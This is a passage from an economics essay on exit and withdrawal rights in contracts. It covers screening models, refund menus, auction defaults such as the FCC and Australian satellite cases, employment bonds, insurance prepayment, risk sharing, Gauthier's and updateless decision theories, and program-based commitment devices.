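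The result extends to auctions. When bidders learn their values in stages and can't withdraw, the seller does best with two rounds, in which bidders first choose a premium from a menu and then bid. If bidders can withdraw, the seller does no better than with an ordinary auction held after everyone knows their value.

### How much a seller may keep

A right to leave can be partial. Krähmer and Strausz let the seller keep up to some amount B when the buyer withdraws, which is equivalent to making the buyer's outside option worse by B after signing. In the original example, with one kind of buyer and a coat that costs nothing, the best contracts are:

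| Most the seller may keep | Advance fee | Later price | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Up to 0.125, the fee only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Above that, the buyer won't sign unless the seller also lowers the later price, which leads to fewer returned coats.

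With several kinds of buyer, a single contract remains best as long as B is no more than the smallest expected gain that any kind of buyer gets at the best single price. For hopeful and doubtful buyers this limit is 0.061. The right to withdraw makes no difference once B reaches the largest fee the seller would charge under a binding contract, here 0.339. Krähmer and Strausz don't work out the best contracts between these limits, but they show that the lower limit is always above zero, so their result still holds with a small deposit.

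Return postage works in the same way. Suppose the coat costs the seller nothing and sending it back costs 0.1. If the buyer pays the postage, the seller charges 0.55, and he keeps the coat when it is worth at least 0.45 to him. On average, she earns 0.3025 and he gains 0.051. If she pays the postage, she charges 0.45 and he keeps the coat in the same cases, but she earns 0.2025 and he gains 0.151. Making the buyer pay raises her earnings by exactly 0.1, as a fee of that size would.

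### The European right to withdraw

The European Union's Directive 2011/83/EU gave consumers who buy at a distance, such as online or by mail order, 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. As adopted, it required sellers to refund everything the consumer had paid, but allowed them to make the consumer pay for returning the goods. It also made contract terms that restrict the right to withdraw non-binding.

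According to the directive's preamble, distance buyers have this right because they can't see the goods before concluding the contract. They may try on a garment, as they would in a shop, but not wear it. Krähmer and Strausz distinguish this purpose from that of a cooling-off period for doorstep sales, which is meant to protect customers from surprise or pressure by a salesperson. Judging by their model, the distance buyer's right achieves its purpose, since the online seller offers the contract a shop would.

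The seller can't gain from the rule, since it only removes options that she had. Buyers can gain or lose, and total surplus can rise or fall. Krähmer and Strausz explain why but give no figures for consumers. The table gives figures computed in their model, averaged per customer and again assuming that the coat costs 1/4.

| Buyers | Contract | Seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half doubtful, half hopeful | Binding | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.336 |
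| | With withdrawal | 0.186 | 0.084 | 0.270 |
| Half doubtful, half with 21 possible uses instead of two | Binding | 0.362 | 0.014 | 0.375 |
| | With withdrawal | 0.335 | 0.057 | 0.393 |
| Two-thirds doubtful, one-third certain of a value of 1 | Binding | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| | With withdrawal | 0.260 | 0.047 | 0.307 |

Buyers gain from the right to withdraw in the first two markets, and in the second, total surplus rises too. An enthusiast with 21 possible uses for the coat will value it at about 0.95 on average. Under binding contracts, the seller sets a later price of 0.936 in the doubtful buyers' contract, making it nearly worthless so that enthusiasts won't choose it. With withdrawal rights, she charges everyone 0.852, and more doubtful buyers end up with a coat.

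In the third market, the right to leave hurts buyers overall. Under a binding contract, the seller can offer everyone an upfront fee of 0.125 and a later price of 0.5, so buyers who are certain of their value pay 0.625 in total for a good they value at 1. If buyers can leave, she cannot charge the fee. Low prices would then earn her too little from the doubtful buyers, so she raises the price to 0.875 and sells mainly to the certain ones. The certain buyers' gain falls from 0.375 to 0.125, while the doubtful buyers' gain rises from zero to less than 0.01.

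All this assumes a seller without competitors. Under perfect competition, sellers would offer the coat at cost with a full refund even if no law required the refund. Krähmer and Strausz expect sellers with some market power to behave more like the monopolist.

The model also leaves out reasons for a right to withdraw that have nothing to do with fit. The threat of returns discourages sellers from sending shoddy goods, although a seller who wants buyers to trust her quality may offer refunds without being required to. But Krähmer and Strausz also cite a study according to which nearly 20 per cent of consumers may buy products intending to use them and send them back.

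### Where a single price stops being best

Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, find necessary and sufficient conditions for a single posted price to be optimal. When these conditions fail and there are two types of buyer, the best contract randomizes the allocation only for the type expected to value the good less.

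Heumann's *Supplement to “Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint”* (2020) gives an example of why chance can help. The coat again costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, but when he signs he already knows whether it is above or below 1/2. The seller offers two contracts. One lets him buy at 1/2. The other gives him a 50 per cent chance to buy at 1/4, and otherwise he gets nothing.

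A buyer who knows only that his value is above 1/2 expects to gain 0.25 from either contract, so he is willing to take the certain price. The seller can make him prefer it by slightly lowering the odds of winning the lottery. A buyer with a value below 1/2 takes the lottery and buys if he wins and his value is at least 1/4. The seller earns 0.25 from the first group and 0.031 from the second, for a total of 0.281, compared with 0.25 from a single price. Nobody loses money, although a buyer who learns that his value is 0.6 will wish he had taken the lottery.

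The lottery does what a fee would do if fees were possible. The seller couldn't simply offer a price of 1/4, because everyone would take it. The example falls outside Krähmer and Strausz's result because they assume every kind of buyer could turn out to have any value.

A single price may still not be far from the best contract. *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing*, a 2019 paper on charging different groups different prices, treats each kind of buyer as a separate market. No contract with a right to withdraw can earn more than a seller who could recognise each kind and charge it its own best price. The paper uses this bound to prove, under its assumptions, that a single price earns at least half as much as the best such contract. In the lottery example, a seller who recognised both groups would charge them 1/2 and 1/4 and earn 0.3125, so a single price of 1/2 earns at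 least 80 per cent of the maximum.

### When the seller controls what buyers learn

*Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint* (Heumann, 2020) goes further and lets the seller decide how the buyer learns his value, for example by revealing a product's features one at a time. The buyer may still withdraw at the end, when he is fully informed.

In the best procedure, the buyer learns a rising lower limit on his value. At each moment he reports whether his value is higher than the limit, and the process stops when he says it isn't. With uniform values and no costs, a buyer who stops at v gets the coat with probability 0.18/(1 − v)², at a price of v. The probability reaches 1 at v = 0.576, and every buyer with a higher value buys at that price.

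A buyer who knows only that his value is above 0.3 could stop there. He would then have a 37 per cent chance of paying 0.3 for something worth 0.65 on average, for an expected gain of 0.13. He also expects 0.13 if he continues honestly, so he has no reason to stop early. Once he knew his exact value, he would want to go back and claim a lower one, but by then it would be too late.

The seller earns 0.334 instead of 0.25, and the buyer's expected gain falls from 0.125 to 0.090. Less value is also lost, because buyers with low values sometimes get the coat. But Heumann's procedure loses more value when values range from 1 to 2, because it leaves some buyers without a coat, while a price of 1 sells to everyone.

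The model gives the seller complete control over what the buyer learns, which few shops have, but it helps explain what a right to inspect protects. If the seller could also hide the coat's features until the sale was final, she would reveal nothing and sell it for 1/2, again collecting the entire surplus.

### Larger orders and changing costs

A single contract is also not always best when the seller can vary the quantity, because she can then offer different amounts to different kinds of buyer. Andrade, Castro-Pires and Moreira (2023), in *The Effect of Exit Rights on Cost-based Procurement Contracts*, report that Krähmer and Strausz proved this in a later paper, under certain conditions on the odds.

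Andrade and colleagues find a case with variable effort in which a single contract is again best. A public agency hires a firm that has a private estimate of a project's cost. The firm later learns whether the cost is high or low. It can then leave or, if it stays, decide how much effort to put into reducing the cost. If leaving late is nearly as good for the firm as never signing, the agency should ignore the estimate and base payment only on the final cost.

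The reason is that the effort incentives the agency prefers conflict with those that keep firms honest. A firm with a favorable cost estimate will probably have low costs, and the agency must pay it enough that it doesn't pose as a high-cost firm. To make posing less profitable, the agency would like to weaken effort incentives for high-cost firms, especially after a favorable estimate. But to get honest estimates from firms that can leave, the agency must offer weaker incentives after an unfavorable one.

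If an agency asks for estimates anyway and underestimates how attractive it is to leave, every firm may report the lowest cost and then quit if the true cost is high. Andrade and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why public projects so often exceed their budgets. They cite a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, of which 86 per cent cost more than first estimated. This fits the model, but overly optimistic builders would produce the same pattern.

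Competition helps the agency only if leaving is costly. The agency can then pay less to a firm that promised low costs and turns out to have high ones, and with many bidders it can learn their estimates while leaving them almost no profit. If leaving is cheap, any bidder can claim the lowest cost, win, and walk away from a bad project. To prevent this, the agency has to leave every bidder some profit, and the total profit grows without limit as more firms bid.

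### Refunds that sellers choose

Where the law doesn't require a full refund, a seller can set her own refund terms. Alaei, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Refund Mechanisms*, study menus in which each entry has a price and a refund. The buyer chooses an entry before he sees the item, and participation has to be worthwhile for him only at that point.

Each entry is equivalent to an option contract. The refund is the later price, since a buyer who keeps the item gives up the refund, and the difference between price and refund is the advance fee. The hopeful buyers' contract becomes a price of 0.589 with a refund of 0.25, and the doubtful buyers' contract a price of 0.625 with a refund of 0.5. Alaei and colleagues prove more generally that when some kinds of buyer are more likely than others to have high values, those kinds choose a lower price and a lower refund. A withdrawal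 right collapses the menu because it requires the refund to equal the price, which sets every fee to zero.

The menus don't need to be long. If a T-shirt comes in five sizes and a buyer is equally likely to receive each one, the seller never needs more than six entries. Alaei and colleagues also give fast methods for calculating the best menu of any length.

*Screening Frontiers* (2026) proves that a single non-refundable price is optimal when buyers who expect to value the good more are also less certain of its value in proportional terms. Suppose a coat costs the seller nothing, some buyers know it is worth 0.4 to them, and the others have a value that is uniform between 0 and 1. At a non-refundable price of 0.4, everyone buys. If the seller added a refund of 0.3, the buyers who are certain would never use it, while the others, who already expected to gain from buying, would gain a further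 0.045 on average.

### Partners who decide together again and again

People who can't pay each other can still trade influence over time. Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, consider two people who must repeatedly agree on an action, such as business partners who set an advertising budget every month. Each month, each partner privately learns which budget she prefers and has a reason to exaggerate that preference to pull the decision towards it.

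The remedy is to give a partner who reports an extreme preference more say this month and less in later months. If the partners can't leave and care enough about the future, this comes as close to efficiency as one likes. Vinicius Carrasco and William Fuchs had already shown that this arrangement also ends with one partner making all the decisions.

If either partner can leave at any time, the arrangement can't reduce a partner's future influence so far that she would prefer to quit. This limits how much she can be made to give up now, much as a withdrawal right limits the advance fee a seller can charge. Caro Burnett and Carrasco prove that when partners can leave, some inefficiency remains no matter how patient they are.

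The right to leave also prevents a permanent dictatorship if both partners have it. Power keeps shifting between them, and in the long run the initial balance of power doesn't matter. If only one partner can leave, she eventually makes every decision.

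## Whether players can be held to an outcome they would refuse

Many players can leave, but they lose something if they do. An auction winner can fail to pay and lose its deposit, and an employee can resign and repay a bonus. What they would lose by leaving also affects what they promise in the first place.

### What a bond does to a bid

Suppose a government sells a licence that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and nobody will know which until after the auction. A bidder who must pay whatever he offered will offer at most 50, the average value.

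Now suppose he can default, which means handing the licence back and losing only a bond D that he deposited beforehand. If D is below 50, he pays only when the licence is worth 100. An offer of b gains him 100 − b half the time and costs him D the other half, so he expects

½(100 − b) − ½D,

which is zero at b = 100 − D. With a bond of 10, he offers up to 90 and defaults half the time.

The headline price rises from 50 to 90, but the government's average revenue stays at 50 because it collects either 90 or 10. Average revenue is also 50 with any other bond below 50. In effect, the bidder has bought an option, much like the ones in Krähmer and Strausz's model, with the bond as the advance fee.

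Default does more harm when bidders differ, because the auction can favour the bidder with less to lose over the one who would make better use of the licence. Suppose a better-run company would make the licence worth 20 more in either case, and the government could recover the full price from it in court. This company offers up to 70. A rival who can lose only a bond of 10 outbids it, pays 70 if the licence proves valuable and otherwise defaults, after which the better company buys the licence for 20. The government still collects 50 on average, but the licence is worth only 60 on average to whoever ends up with it, instead of 70.

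### Winners who did not pay

In April 1993 two unknown Sydney companies won Australia's first satellite-television licences, beating a consortium that included the media owners Rupert Murdoch and Kerry Packer. Hi Vision bid A$212 million and Ucom A$177 million, more than double what the industry expected, according to the South China Morning Post's *Showdown over scandal satellite TV licences*. *Inquiry into Australian TV fiasco* (Milliken, 1993) reported that the government had waived its usual 5 per cent deposit and charged a registration fee of only A$500. Both companies had apparently made several bids.

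At the end of July, the high bidders admitted that they could not pay by the deadline. The government then required a 5 per cent deposit from later bidders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993). McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* records that after the high bidders withdrew, the prices were A$117 million and A$77 million, together half the original total.

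Without a deposit, a bidder does better with several bids than with one. Suppose the highest rival bid is 60, and a company bids 100, 90, 80 and 70. It wins at 100, withdraws its three highest bids and takes the licence at 70. The company can find out what it needs to beat before choosing its price, while other bidders have to guess.

The United States tried a larger deposit in 1996, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold the "C block" of mobile-phone spectrum to small businesses. According to the FCC, 90 bidders won 493 licences and could pay 90 per cent of the price over ten years. ABI's *The FCC v. Powers of the Bankruptcy Courts* reports that the largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.74 billion for 63 licences and paid $474 million down. Many winners decided they had overpaid, and they defaulted or went bankrupt.

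The FCC offered several forms of relief, including an amnesty. According to the FCC, NextWave instead filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a company under court protection, on the day it had to choose. The FCC treated the licences as cancelled and auctioned the spectrum again. By its count, bidders offered about $16.3 billion for spectrum that NextWave and another company had held. But a federal court ruled that bankruptcy law barred the FCC from cancelling licences solely because the holder had missed its payments. eWeek's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave* reports that the Supreme Court agreed by 8 votes to 1.

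The bidder in the bond example has to decide as soon as he learns the value. NextWave had longer to decide, and the spectrum became more valuable while it waited. The Justice Department had warned the Supreme Court that winners could use bankruptcy to hoard licences until market prices rose to match their bids. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie report in *The Greatest Auction in History* that the FCC had already stopped offering instalment payments in 1997.

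Since 1994 the FCC has had a stricter rule for winners who default before they receive a licence. They owe the difference between their bid and the winning bid at the next auction, if that is lower, plus 3 per cent of whichever bid is lower. If a bidder defaults on a bid of 100 and the licence then sells for 60, he owes 41.80. In the bond example, the licence resells for nothing, so a defaulter owes his whole bid. If he has the money to pay it, he again has no reason to offer more than 50.

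Two companies linked to the satellite broadcaster Dish defaulted on some of their winning bids in 2015, after the FCC found they did not qualify for small-business discounts. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion*, reports that the 200 licences had originally sold for $3.4 billion and that Dish had paid $500 million towards any shortfall. Dish's parent company, EchoStar, would therefore owe more only if a new auction raised less than $2.9 billion.

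That auction, in June 2026, raised $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). In July the FCC (2026) told the companies that their remaining bill was $0, so the government got its money after an eleven-year wait. The rule had also given EchoStar a reason to bid, since below the threshold each dollar it added to another company's price took a dollar off its own bill. Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction* reports that EchoStar basically bid until the total reached $2.9 billion, and won only two markets, in Guam, for $1 million.

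In South Korea, failing to pay cost a winner even less. Stage X, a new mobile operator, bid 430.1 billion won in 2024 for spectrum with a base price of 74.2 billion, according to CMS's *5G regulation and law in South Korea*. It was supposed to have raised 205 billion won in capital, but Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Cancels StageX 4th Telecom License* reports that the company register showed 10 million won, or about $7,000. The 43 billion won that Stage X had paid did not act as a bond, because the government refunded it after revoking the licence in July, according to The Korea Times (2024).

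### Handing back the North Sea

Germany is deciding how much offshore-wind developers should pay to give up their sites. In 2023 the oil companies TotalEnergies and BP won four sites with bids totalling €12.6 billion. On 2 December 2026 the German cabinet approved a one-time option to return sites from the 2023 and 2024 auctions. The option covers six sites, with a capacity of 9.5 gigawatts and original bids of €15.6 billion, according to IWR's *Offshore-Windenergie unter Druck* (2026). Parliament has not yet voted on it.

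A company that returns a site would give up its legal claims and hand over its survey data for a flat sum, but would still owe its penalties in full (Offshore Engineer, *Germany Plans One-Time Offshore Wind Site Returns, Financial Relief*, 2026). Neither it nor its subsidiaries could bid for the same site again. Without that ban, a winner could return a site and try to buy it back for less, as the Australian bidders did.

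The developers don't accept that they simply bid too much. *Kabinett will zu teuer erkaufte Offshore-Windparkrechte für 9,5 Gigawatt neu vergeben* (Weber, 2026) reports that they blame late grid connections and the government's plan to guarantee prices for new wind farms from 2027, which would let competitors sell electricity more cheaply. If they are right, the government would be holding them to their bids after changing the conditions they bid under. The government also has a practical reason to let them go. gCaptain's *Germany Allows Energy Majors to Hand Back Costly Wind Leases* (2026) reports that it worries developers will cancel projects just before construction and leave new grid connections unused. An early return at least leaves time to find another developer.

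In Britain, EnBW and a joint venture of JERA and BP gave up the Morgan site in the Irish Sea in January 2026, after five years of planning. The Maritime Executive's *UK Will Rebid Offshore Wind Lease* reports that EnBW expected to write off €1.2 billion. That loss didn't keep EnBW in the project, because the money was already spent and would be gone whether or not the company left. A bond can discourage a company from leaving only if the company can still get it back by staying.

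### What courts will enforce

A large enough bond would keep almost anyone from leaving, but the law limits how much people can lose by leaving, especially at work. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that presumed a worker guilty of fraud if he took an advance on his wages and then quit without repaying it. German law lets an employee whose contract is for more than five years leave after five years, with six months' notice.

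An employer may still try to charge a worker for leaving. Japan bans contracts that set a penalty in advance for a worker who breaks them. In China an employer can recover the cost of special training, but only in proportion to the time left in the agreed term. If a firm spent 50,000 yuan training someone who agreed to stay for five years, and she leaves after three, she owes at most 20,000. California banned most "stay-or-pay" terms in contracts signed from January 2026. India is more permissive, and in 2025 its Supreme Court upheld a state-owned bank's requirement that an employee pay 200,000 rupees for leaving within three years.

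Commercial parties have more freedom. English courts enforce a charge for breach unless it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a charge of £85 for overstaying in a free car park. American courts generally ask whether the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. A bond that covers only the seller's loss can be enough, as the FCC's rule shows, but a seller who needs to threaten more than her loss may not be able to collect.

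The rule against penalties doesn't protect a buyer from Crémer and McLean's lottery, in which he owes 12 for an item worth 4 to him. The rule covers only payments for breaking a contract, and the 12 is the price he agreed to.

Bankruptcy is a limit that no contract can remove. A bidder with assets of 30 who promises to pay 1,000 if he defaults has in effect posted a bond of 30, so he will offer up to 70 for the licence. (Governments can do more to the people they tax than sellers can do to buyers. In the United States, for example, most recent income-tax debts survive bankruptcy.)

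### Paying in advance

A seller who is paid in advance doesn't need a court to collect the money. Life insurance shows how far advance payment can replace legal enforcement, because the insurer has to keep its promise while the customer can stop paying at any time.

Suppose a policy pays 100,000 when the customer dies. Her expected claim is 500 in the first year. In the second year it is 1,000 if she has stayed healthy, as four customers in five do, and 5,000 if she has fallen ill. Everyone can see which, and competing insurers charge the expected claim. An insurer that charged everyone the second-year average of 1,800 would lose its healthy customers to rivals and keep only the ill ones. But the customer can pay extra in the first year in return for a guaranteed price in the second:

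| Extra paid in year 1 | Year 1 premium | Guaranteed year 2 premium | Who leaves after year 1 | Total if the customer stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5,000 | Healthy customers | 5,500 |
| 400 | 900 | 3,000 | Healthy customers | 3,900 |
| 800 | 1,300 | 1,000 | Nobody | 2,300 |

In the last row, the 800 exactly covers the insurer's expected loss on customers who fall ill, and healthy customers have no reason to leave because no other insurer charges less. All three contracts cost the average customer 2,300, but only the last protects her fully against becoming expensive to insure. That contract works only if she can afford 1,300 in the first year.

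Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri tested this idea on American term life insurance in a 2003 article. Their data included every future premium, so they could see how much of its cost each policy moved into the early years. Every policy moved some, and those that moved more had fewer lapses and cost less in total over the period of coverage, as one would expect if they kept more of their healthy customers.

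People who leave for other reasons can also lose this prepayment. Daniel Gottlieb and Kent Smetters argued in 2021 that many customers let their policies lapse because they forget to pay or run short of cash, and that insurers earn money from them. These customers lose the extra premium without having planned to leave.

### Sharing a harvest without a court

When nobody can pay in advance, people may keep their promises because they want to go on dealing with each other. Suppose that each year one of two farmers harvests 16 bags of grain and the other 4, and chance decides who gets which. Each farmer's welfare is the square root of the number of bags she eats. If each eats only her own harvest, her welfare averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3. If they always share equally, each eats 10 bags a year, and her welfare is about 3.16.

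The lucky farmer would raise her welfare by 0.84 this year by keeping all 16 bags. If the other farmer then never shares with her again, she loses 0.16 in every later year. So full sharing is possible only if each farmer counts next year's welfare at least 84 per cent as much as this year's. If they count it at 80 per cent, the lucky one can be trusted to hand over about 4.5 bags, but not 6. Below 67 per cent, they don't share at all.

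Ethan Ligon, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall developed a general model of such arrangements in a 2002 article. When the temptation to leave is strong, the lucky household gives less and gets a better deal in later years. If both households then have average harvests, the one that received help eats a little less than the other, so the help is partly a gift and partly a loan. Thomas and Worrall had earlier analysed wage contracts that either side can abandon. The wage stays the same until one side would rather leave, and then changes just enough to keep that side in.

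Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested their model on records of household income and consumption from three Indian villages. Earlier work had found that a household's consumption fell when its income fell, which rules out perfect risk sharing. The right to leave could fully explain how consumption responded to income over time, but not how consumption was distributed across households. The second result leaves room for other influences, but the first suggests that the households were sharing about as much risk as people can when nobody can force them to.

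### Parfit's hitchhiker

All these remedies assume that players leave whenever they would gain by leaving. Some philosophers doubt that rational players would. In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to rescue him for a reward. The man has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay when they reach his home. Once home, he will have nothing to gain by paying, and he is a bad liar, so the driver sees that he won't pay and drives off without him.

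The rescue would pass the ex-post test, because the man would much rather pay and live than be left in the desert. But once rescued, he could refuse to pay and keep the benefit, as Dan could in Healy's example of a public good. A deposit, a court or the prospect of a second rescue would solve his problem, none of which is in the example.

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps her side of a bargain with people she expects to keep theirs. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever that pays. Suppose two people each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves her with 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser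 fools one of them. The average payoffs are

constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 2rq.

If half the people are constrained, p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, constrained people average 1.35 and the others average 1.2. If q rises to 0.4, constrained people average 1.25 and the others 1.4, so cheats do better. Gauthier's argument therefore works only where people are fairly good at reading each other. Parfit made his hitchhiker a bad liar for the same reason.

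Parfit objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. Suppose someone profits from being known to carry out her threats whatever the cost. She threatens to blow up herself and her neighbour unless he hands over his food, and he refuses. Being that kind of person was useful until then, but it would be odd to call it rational to carry out this threat.

Gauthier changed his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he asked whether a person who carries out her plan does better than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker does, so he should pay, but the woman with the bomb does not, so she should not light it. This is close to the ex-post test, applied to a promise instead of a mechanism.

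Read literally, though, the new test also lets people walk away from gambles that have gone badly. A bidder who agreed to pay 40 for a licence that turns out to be worthless is worse off paying than if he had never bid. Similarly, a homeowner who agreed to pay her insurance premium at the end of the year, and had no fire, is worse off paying than if she had never bought the insurance.

Another group of theories, the "updateless" decision theories, holds them to these gambles. These theories recommend the action that belongs to the best overall policy, even after the person has learned that it will leave her worse off. Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging" (2009) is the standard test. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. An updateless agent pays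 on tails, because the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss.

This agent would honour a binding contract without any bond. But she has to judge her policies from some point in time, and the choice of point matters. A bidder with a value of 0.3 would accept the entry fee of 1/6 if she judged it before learning her value, but refuse it if she judged it afterwards. When there is a contract, she can judge from the moment she signed it, but in real life there is often no such moment.

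The gap is wider when nobody actually promised anything. Gauthier wants people to keep to terms they would have agreed to in a fair bargain. A bargain is fair, roughly, if nobody has improved his position by making others worse off than if they had never met him. The seller who threatens A and B with C's purchase would therefore have to drop her threat before the bargaining began. But people would agree to all sorts of things in some situation, so Gauthier has to explain why this bargain should bind them. He answers that keeping to it brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may persuade people who value voluntary association, but it gives a selfish person no reason to comply. Defences of compulsory taxation that rest on hypothetical consent have the same weakness.

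Even if Gauthier is right, a hitchhiker who doesn't pay has merely misjudged his own interests. Most people would say that he has also wronged the driver. They may pay because they care about not wronging the driver, which gives the driver a simpler reason to trust them.

### Committing by machine

A player who can hand the decision to a device doesn't need to be trustworthy. Suppose that in the game with payoffs of 0 to 3, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise cheats, both get 2. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then cheat and she would get at most 1.

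Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalised this in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). They showed that, in any two-player game, devices whose commitments depend on each other can achieve every feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff she can guarantee herself. Commitment is voluntary, since either player may still play the original game without a device. In the proof, as with the programs, each device plays its part of the agreed outcome if the other device matches, and otherwise punishes the other player as hard as the game allows.

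The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. In the same game, the players could agree to toss a coin between cooperating and letting the first player cheat the second. The first would average 2.5 and the second 1, which is all the second would get if both cheated. Half the time she would be held to a payoff of 0, although she would rather leave once she saw the coin. "Individually rational" here means only that she can't guarantee herself more on average.

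These devices assume the players know each other's payoffs. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) add devices that reveal a player's private information only under certain conditions. They prove a folk theorem with sufficient conditions for efficient outcomes, and find cases in which conditional disclosure achieves full cooperation but unconditional disclosure does not.

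The condition can matter, for example when two countries dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 20. Country A wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and only A knows which. It would accept no less than 60 if strong and no less than 20 if weak. If B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A is strong, B does best to offer 20, which leads to war whenever A is strong. A strong A could prove its strength by revealing where its troops are, but that would cut its chance of winning to 0.5, and B would then offer only 30, so A keeps its positions secret and fights. If A can instead reveal them only to a program that is bound to offer 60 in return, the war doesn't happen, and B gets 40 instead of the 0 it would expect from fighting a strong A.

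DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how to implement conditional disclosure with computer programs that can read each other's code, though most people and firms can't be inspected as easily.

### When nobody knows who will keep a promise

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a party who proposes a contract and may later break it, when only she knows how tempted she will be to do so. In the main example, a borrower offers an interest rate r and an investor decides how much to lend. Lending an amount i costs the investor i + i²/2 and brings the borrower 2i. She then either repays i + ri or defaults. If she defaults, a court gives the investor all her assets, and he can recover nothing beyond them.

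An investor who expects repayment lends i = r, which leaves the borrower with r − r². She would like to offer a rate of 0.5, borrow 0.5, repay 0.75 and keep 0.25. She can do this if everyone knows her assets are worth at least 0.75. If they are known to be worth only 0.39, the best rate she can credibly offer is 0.3. She then borrows 0.3, owes exactly 0.39 and keeps 0.21.

Suppose the investor can't tell the two borrowers apart. If he trusted anyone who offered a rate of 0.5, the poorer borrower would make that offer too, borrow 0.5, default and keep 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. The richer borrower therefore can't prove that she is richer by making a generous offer. Li shows that both end up offering 0.3 and keeping 0.21, however rare the poorer borrowers are.

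A compromise, such as a single rate somewhat above 0.3 that the richer borrower repays and the poorer one doesn't, would collapse, because the richer borrower could offer a slightly lower rate on a smaller loan. She would save on interest, whereas a borrower who planned to default would never pay the interest and would only lose from the smaller loan. The investor should therefore conclude that whoever offers the lower rate means to repay, and lend accordingly. This inference relies on the Intuitive Criterion, a standard limit on what people may infer from an unexpected move. Li points out that models of repeated dealings have reached the opposite conclusion, that private information about commitment does shape contracts.

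The result implies that public information about borrowers, such as a credit rating, helps only if it rules out the least reliable ones. Suppose three borrowers have assets of 0.39, 0.56 and 0.75. A rating that separates the poorest from the other two lets those two borrow at 0.4 and keep 0.24 each, while the poorest still keeps 0.21. The richest gains nothing from being richer than the other borrower in her rating band, because everyone in a band borrows on the terms of its poorest member.
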